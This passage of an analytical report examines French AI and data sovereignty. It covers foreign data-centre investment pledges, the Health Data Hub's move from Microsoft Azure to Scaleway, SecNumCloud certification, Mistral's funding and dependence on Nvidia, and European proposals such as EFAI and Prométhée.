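The €109 billion pledged in 2025 and the €93 billion announced in June 2026 cannot be added together, because they overlap and the second total also covers other industries. Brookfield, the Canadian investor behind Data4, raised its plans to €30 billion in 2026, a figure that includes its 2025 pledge. *France attracted over EUR110 billion in AI and data center pledges* (Chang, 2026) attributes more than €110 billion of AI pledges to the June event, which cannot be right if all 71 projects came to €93 billion. Brookfield's full €30 billion and SoftBank's €75 billion already make €105 billion, so counting earlier pledges again probably explains most of the difference. The 2025 list also seems to include earlier pledges, since Equinix's €0.6 billion matches one it made in May 2024.

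The named data centre projects, each counted once and excluding Fluidstack, add up to about €175 billion at most. The total is closer to €120 billion with the lower Emirati figure and only SoftBank's first phase. Both totals omit some smaller 2026 projects with no published cost.

The prices are not comparable either. SoftBank's plan works out at €15 billion per gigawatt and the Fouju campus at about €36 billion, most likely because SoftBank's figure excludes most of the processors, which tenants would supply. Gigawatts are therefore a better guide than euros to what France would get.

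### Where the four tests lead

All these projects are located in France, so French and European law applies to them. But American operators also answer to the US government, and Emirati operators to the UAE government. Chatelain considers a site in France necessary but not sufficient for controlling data.

Critics sometimes overstate the extent of foreign ownership. *Data centers en France* (Kloetzli, 2026) cites the inquiry for the claim that non-European companies account for more than 90% of the grid capacity reserved for data centres. In the inquiry's own table, developers from outside the EU account for about 53%, French developers for 44% and other European developers for 3%. The claim may come from misreading another figure, the 9% of capacity that belongs to French companies specialising in data centres. Most of the other French developers are property companies and energy suppliers,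 which prepare sites for other companies.

The owner of a data centre building may have little say over the computing done there. DataOne, which is developing a site at Eybens, near Grenoble, told a hearing at the Assemblée nationale that its capital is entirely European. But it supplies only the building, power and security. Its customer there, the Emirati company Core42, brings the processors and decides who uses them. Foreign companies also rent computing capacity that a French company owns. The American company Microsoft has agreed to use part of the capacity that France's Mistral is building in Europe, according to La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026).

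Replacement is the hardest test to pass. If a foreign operator left, France would keep the building and its grid connection, which has some value because a new connection takes four years or more. But France would still need processors, and the data centres now buy all their AI chips from Nvidia.

### The case for hosting foreign data centres

The government can argue that capacity on French soil is better than none. *Déploiement actuel et à venir des centres de données en France* (2026), by the think tank The Shift Project, estimates that data centres abroad account for 60% of the electricity consumption behind French digital use. If AI becomes as vital as the power grid, the state can at least inspect, tax and regulate machines within its borders. An investor who has spent billions on data centres in France also has something to lose in a dispute with the government, which is close to what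 the 2024 commission meant by interdependence. Extra electricity sales would help to pay for the grid, as long as the new sites cover the cost of reinforcing it.

The jobs argument is weaker. Montor (2026), in *Data centers*, reports that the industry promises 50,000 direct jobs by 2030, but also cites the consultancy Trendeo, which counted 2,800 jobs for €67 billion of data centre investment in 2025, or about €24 million per job. A recruitment specialist cited by Chatelain expects about 30 operating jobs per 100 megawatts. At that rate, Fouju's 1.4 gigawatts would create around 420 jobs, in line with the 300 to 500 its backers promise. Construction employs more people, but only for a few years.

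### What the critics say

Chatelain's main objection is that the profits go elsewhere. Nvidia earns the money from the chips, mostly foreign funds collect the returns on the buildings, and selling computing power generates the largest share of the value. If an American cloud company does the selling, most of that value leaves the EU. Digital Realty, an American operator, told her that it earns 60% of its French revenue from non-European customers. In *Une enquête sur nos vulnérabilités*, a short summary of the inquiry, she calls for a moratorium on data centres that don't serve sovereignty, and for public control over where developers build them.

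Some business voices share part of this view. The Institut Montaigne, a liberal think tank, wrote that the summit's investments were not enough to give France strategic control. *France's energy advantage is its AI edge, if it keeps it* (Stan, 2026) reports that Mistral wants France to reserve its cheap nuclear power for European firms. Mistral would benefit from this, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. A foreign data centre does little harm if there are enough grid connections for everyone, but if they are scarce, it takes one that a European company or a factory might have used.

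RTE sees no national shortage. It expects large data centres to use 21 to 32 terawatt-hours in 2035, while France now exports 80 to 100 a year. The Shift Project has a high scenario in which data centres use 80 terawatt-hours by then, and it warns that the surplus could disappear by 2035 as cars, heating and industry switch to electricity. The forecasts differ largely over how many projects developers will build. The government promotes these projects, but its assurance about electricity supply relies on many of them not being built.

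Grid connections are already in short supply around Paris, in Lorraine and near Valenciennes, where industry and data centres compete for them. RTE has been connecting applicants in the order they applied, but in early 2026 it proposed connecting whoever is ready first. Chatelain fears that this would help the hyperscalers, which have the money to be ready. The state can reorder the queue, but only among industrial projects, so it cannot move a factory ahead of a data centre.

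Water use is another complaint. The campaign group Data for Good estimates that a 400-megawatt site planned at Gauriaguet, near Bordeaux, would need as much water each year as 209,000 people and as much electricity as 730,000 homes (Loupia, 2026, *Un seul data center girondin pèserait 92 % de la puissance*). Comparisons with homes call for caution because sources use very different conversion rates. AFP equated Fouju's 850 megawatts with 200,000 homes, but Data for Good's rate would give about 1.5 million.

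### One gigawatt by the end of 2028

On 15 November 2026 Macron made a narrower proposal, for Europe to acquire one gigawatt of computing capacity before the end of 2028, at a cost of about €50 billion over five years (Njeh, 2026, *IA : Macron veut doter l’Europe d’un gigawatt de capacité de calcul*). He also wants part of Europe's capacity reserved for European users, and said the gigawatt would allow Mistral to keep competing.

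One gigawatt is small next to the nearly 21 gigawatts that developers had reserved in France by October 2026, according to Breizh-Info's *Centres de donnée Data centers* (2026), an article on the Shift Project's study. At €50 billion, Macron's gigawatt costs more than three times as much as one of SoftBank's, which suggests he is including the processors in the price this time. The date leaves about two years, half the usual wait for a grid connection, so any French share would have to come from projects already well advanced. He mentioned a possible European fund for technological sovereignty but gave no amount.

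Reserving capacity for French and European companies amounts to accepting the critics' main point, because it would be unnecessary if data centres in France already served those companies by default. Macron has not accepted a moratorium on foreign projects, and European users with guaranteed access would still be running on American chips. He has also yet to say how large the reserved share would be, or who would make data-centre owners turn away higher-paying customers.

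## Sovereignty in the choice of cloud providers, software and AI developers

The French state buys computing as well as subsidising it. When a ministry chooses a supplier, it has to decide how much money, time and quality to give up for independence. The longest dispute over such a choice concerns the Health Data Hub (now the Plateforme des données de santé), a public body that Parliament created in July 2019 to help researchers use health records.

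### Why the hub chose Microsoft

In February 2019 the officials preparing the hub finished comparing possible hosts and chose Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The Health Data Hub (2024) later published their objections to the other candidates:

| Candidate | Objection |
|---|---|
| OVH (France) | No graphics processors in the part of its cloud certified for health data |
| Santéos (France) | €2.5 million and five to eight months of work |
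| Docaposte (France) | No processors suited to data science |
| Amazon and Google (United States) | Not certified to host health data |

The officials also noted that they had no contract through which to buy from OVH, Santéos, Amazon or Google. They chose Microsoft without a competitive tender, according to Mobile Europe's *Scaleway to replace Microsoft in hosting French Health Data Hub*. Speed seems to have mattered as much as technology, though the eight months that Santéos might have needed look short in hindsight.

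### The privacy case

Eighteen plaintiffs, including patient associations, doctors' unions and free-software groups, asked France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, to suspend the hub. InterHop (2020), an association that supported the case, cited the lack of a tender and the reach of American law as the two main reasons. The EU's Court of Justice had recently found that American surveillance law put no real limits on the use of Europeans' data.

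On 13 October 2020 the Conseil d'État refused the suspension. But it recognised a risk that US intelligence services would request the data, and called for more safeguards under the supervision of the CNIL, the French data protection authority (Hunton Andrews Kurth, 2020). According to a deputy's question to the Assemblée nationale, the health minister, Olivier Véran, promised that year to find a new solution within 18 months. The deadline passed in 2022 at the latest. In December 2023 the CNIL accepted Microsoft as a host for health insurance data.

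The opponents went back to court over a European Medicines Agency project that uses the hub, and lost again. In *Association Les Licornes célestes et autres*, the Conseil d'État (2026) accepted that US authorities might ask for the data through Microsoft's parent company, but found the safeguards sufficient. The data stay in France, the hub replaces names with codes and checks every export for re-identification risk, and the authorisation lasts only three years.

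Laurent Vilbœuf, then the hub's interim director, said under oath in March 2026 that the hub also encrypts stored data and can refuse Microsoft's engineers access (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 6*, 2026). However, he could not say whether the data remain encrypted while Azure processes them, which is when a host can read data most easily.

Two court decisions suggest that the privacy risk is real but small. Vilbœuf seemed more worried about a "kill switch", meaning that Microsoft might stop supplying updates, starting with security updates. Encryption does not protect against that. A witness told the same Assemblée nationale inquiry that Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, lost access overnight to Amazon, Uber and even some French services after President Trump placed him under sanctions.

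### What the dispute cost researchers

The Cour des comptes found that the obstacles created by the choice of Azure had a large financial impact, because the hub produced a return of about €500,000 instead of the expected €54 million. Cyrielle Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, put these figures to Vilbœuf. He replied that the hub had supplied very different ones, and that it is hard to put a monetary value on a treatment avoided or a life saved by a study.

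He did agree that Azure had handicapped the hub and damaged its relations with hospitals and researchers. A minister had already admitted to the Assemblée nationale that the national health database was not in the hub because it lacked a secure enough host. Researchers could only get temporary extracts, project by project, with the CNIL's permission. The hub was supporting about 250 projects by March 2026, but only about 30 had finished and produced results.

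The dispute over hosting did delay research, as the auditors say, but the government deserves more of the blame than the plaintiffs. It could have openly defended its choice of Microsoft or replaced the company in 2022. Instead it promised to leave Microsoft and then stayed, which gave researchers the disadvantages of both options.

Hosting probably isn't the whole explanation either. French hospitals have 54 data warehouses. Of the 16 that France 2030 supports, fewer than half report any scientific publications based on their data, according to What's Up Doc's *Données de santé* (2026), which summarises a Cour des comptes report from November. Boero (2026) reports in *75 millions d'euros pour les données de santé des hôpitaux* that the state has put €75 million into the hospital warehouses, and that the auditors also regret that the warehouses are not fully sovereign.

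### SecNumCloud and the move to Scaleway

SecNumCloud is the French state's attempt to define sovereignty as a list of requirements for cloud services. ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, certifies individual services for three years if they meet its requirements for security and protection from non-European law. Microsoft's Irish subsidiary, which hosts the Health Data Hub, cannot qualify because its parent company is subject to American law.

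A law of May 2024 restricts which private clouds state bodies may use for sensitive data. The government had six months to issue the implementing decree but took almost two years. Until then, opponents of the hub could not rely on the rule in court. The decree came in April 2026 and requires SecNumCloud for sensitive state data, according to Compare the Cloud's *OVHcloud Earns France's Top Security Certification for Its Public Cloud Platform*.

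In July 2025 the hub opened a tender for a stopgap copy of the national database, hosted outside Azure. ActuIA's *AI and Health Data* gave summer 2026 as the target date. This sovereign copy would have run on database software from Oracle, another American company. The hub abandoned the tender because, according to Vilbœuf, the copy would not have been ready before May 2027.

An expert mission then concluded that the hub could move everything in one step, according to *Are We Ready?* (Guardans, 2026). In February 2026 the hub invited offers through the state's cloud purchasing catalogue. This was faster than a new tender, though a Senate inquiry put the catalogue's fees at around 30%. On 23 April the Plateforme des données de santé (2026) announced that it had chosen Scaleway, a subsidiary of the French telecoms group Iliad. No bidder met all of the hub's more than 350 technical requirements,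 and some of the security functions still had to be built.

Scaleway did not have the SecNumCloud certificate either. It had aimed to qualify by the end of 2025, but in July 2026 it still described the certificate as "not yet granted". The supplier the hub is leaving cannot qualify, and the move still removes most of the legal risk because Scaleway has no American parent. But it is unclear how the hub will comply with the April decree if the certificate takes much longer.

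The first stage covers only the main national database and is due at the end of 2026 or in early 2027, according to the Plateforme des données de santé's *Relevé de décisions* (2026). That is more than four years after Véran's deadline. When it is finished, the hub will manage its own copy of the database, so researchers should get data faster. The move may benefit them more than it benefits patients worried about American surveillance.

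SecNumCloud reliably indicates whose law applies to a cloud service, but it is a poor guide to how long the service could run without its American supplier. S3NS, a company in the French defence group Thales, runs Google's cloud technology and obtained SecNumCloud in December 2025. Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification* stresses that S3NS controls operations and can inspect Google's source code. Chatelain objects that such companies still need American updates, which leaves them open to the kill switch.

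### Palantir, office software and the state's assistant

In June 2026 Prime Minister Lecornu announced that the domestic intelligence service, the DGSI, would end its contract with Palantir and had chosen the French company ChapsVision instead, Xinhua reported. Villani had complained about Palantir eight years earlier. The case for sovereignty is easier to make here than in health research, because an intelligence service has obvious reasons to keep its analysis away from a foreign supplier and can justify paying more to do so. Analysts will have to depend on ChapsVision's software before it becomes clear whether it works as well as Palantir's.

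Routine purchases involve more money. Chatelain estimates that public administrations spend €1.5 billion a year on software from non-European suppliers, and that European products could already replace €1 billion of it. That is nearly as much each year as the whole budget for phase two of the AI strategy. Ministries mostly use French suppliers for specialised applications and host much of their data themselves, but they depend on Microsoft for office software, Oracle for databases and VMware for running many virtual machines on one server.

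Lecornu also promised a common "sovereign" AI assistant for about a million state employees, which the government planned to deploy by the end of 2026. It is unclear what makes it sovereign. Xinhua named neither the model nor the host in its report, and Valentin wrote in July that the government had not disclosed the hosting. He asked whether the host had SecNumCloud qualification, and whether an assistant on a non-sovereign cloud could be called sovereign. Mistral would be the obvious supplier of the model, but a French model on an American cloud would raise the same problems as the health hub.

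### Mistral as national champion

When ministers speak of French AI, they usually have in mind Mistral, a company founded in Paris in 2023. The state supports Mistral through an investment by Bpifrance and a framework agreement that the armed forces ministry announced in January 2026. Macron has presented his proposed gigawatt of European computing partly as a way to keep the company competitive.

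Mistral contributes to sovereignty mainly by publishing many of its models as open weights. Anyone can download the weights, which are the numbers that make up a model, and run the model on their own machines. If Mistral failed or a foreign company bought it, a ministry could keep using the version it had, though without improvements.

Valentin objects that Mistral's main investors are not European. This fairly describes its early funding, when American venture capital firms led the first three large rounds: Lightspeed in June 2023 (€105 million), Andreessen Horowitz that December (about €385 million) and General Catalyst in June 2024 (€600 million). But in September 2025 ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, invested €1.3 billion, more than those three rounds combined, for about 11% of the company.

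The amounts invested don't reliably show how much each investor owns, however, because the early investors paid much less per share. The American funds together may well own more than ASML does, and later fundraising may have changed their stakes again. Valentin's claim is out of date about the largest investor but could still be true of outside investors as a group. It is also weak evidence of control, which depends on voting rights and the founders' shares.

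Mistral's dependence on Nvidia is easier to establish. Mistral spent its $830 million loan on Nvidia's processors, and Nvidia is also a shareholder. ASML's investment in Mistral does not change this dependence, because the Dutch company makes machines for chip factories, not AI processors.

Mistral's models are not among the leaders. In December 2026 the strongest publicly available models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best open-weight models are Chinese. Valentin cites Stanford's AI Index, which counted 40 notable American models and three French ones in 2024. A weaker model may be good enough for drafting letters or summarising files, but it is a bigger handicap in software development or research, where users have more reason to pay for the best.

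### The turn to Europe

On 2 December 2026 Macron hosted European leaders and companies at the Tech Creators summit in Paris. Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens promised joint projects. Mistral and ASML will develop computing capacity in Europe, and other projects cover chip design, low-emission aircraft and AI models for designing and testing vehicles, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, and that Europe should invest where dependence was most dangerous.

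The French presidency estimates that the eight companies' projects could add as much as €150 billion a year to European GDP by 2030-2035. Because the presidency is promoting the projects, its estimate should carry little weight until the companies publish budgets. Another 80 companies presented about 30 projects worth just over €3 billion in total.

The summit's main public initiative was the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit research laboratory. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland started it with the European Commission. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) describes the laboratory's purpose as research that takes too long to pay off for venture capital and needs too much computing for universities. The laboratory is meant to look beyond today's language models, publish its work openly and lead to new companies.

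EFAI will start with more than €1 billion. Private partners have committed €800 million of initial funding over five years. They include Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of a German retail group, and the American chip company AMD. The member states plan to add 100 million hours of processor time a year for five years, which equals about 11,400 processors running day and night. Mistral bought more than that with one loan. The laboratory should open in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

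This budget is substantial for research but far too small to compete with the leading American companies. EFAI makes most sense as a bet that the next important method will depend more on ideas than on scale. If the bet succeeds, open publication will also give the results to Google and OpenAI, which can apply them with far more computing power. Europe would then benefit mainly through the researchers it had kept and the companies they founded.

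### The Prométhée proposal

Four French authors want France to compete directly with the world's leading AI developers. They published their "Prométhée" plan in the review Le Grand Continent in July 2026 and set out its cost in September, in *Le prix de l'indépendance à l'âge de l'IA* (Claret-Trentelivres, Doan and colleagues, 2026). They calculate that France would need €620 billion over three years to establish a frontier laboratory, one that builds models as capable as the best in the world. They expect private investors to provide the capital, from French savings and from abroad, and call the plan entirely realistic.

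The sum is about €207 billion a year, or roughly 7% of French GDP, and in total nearly six times the €109 billion pledged in 2025. The plan assumes that savers would accept the risk, that France could connect the computers to the grid in time, and that three years would be enough to catch rivals who are also advancing. Large sites take four to five years to connect, which is hard to reconcile with the last two assumptions.

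Prométhée would also not remove dependence straight away. Much of the money would presumably go on American processors, and foreign investors would want influence in return. Prométhée does at least give a realistic order of magnitude for the cost of an ambition that politicians usually leave without a price. EFAI's opening budget is about one six-hundredth of the one it proposes.

### Three ways to deal with dependence

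People who want France to build frontier models believe that prosperity will depend on access to the best models, and that a foreign government may one day withhold them. If both are true, even €620 billion could be worth spending. But the case weakens if good models remain available for download, because a government cannot recall a copy that already runs on a French computer.

A second group would specialise in a few strengths and spread AI through the economy, as the 2024 commission recommended. This is cheaper and can start with ordinary purchasing, including Chatelain's €1 billion of replaceable software. But fast adoption usually means buying whatever works best today, which is often American.

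Others accept foreign suppliers and try to limit the damage they could do. The Conseil d'État in effect allowed this for health data, and S3NS sells a version of it. This approach is reasonable for many services if the customer can leave. The Health Data Hub had been studying how to leave Azure since 2019 but moved only after ministers insisted, and it then took two and a half months to choose Scaleway.

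Vilbœuf says the long delay occurred because French cloud companies were not ready before. Even in 2026 no bidder met every requirement, which gives his explanation some support. Philippe Latombe, who chaired the inquiry, suspects that French and American suppliers were asked different questions in earlier market studies, and that these studies served to justify choosing Azure. If he is right, the state could have left Azure sooner by requiring less, or by paying a French company to build what was missing. For most public services, that would cost far less than funding a frontier AI laboratory, and the state would also learn how long a replacement takes.
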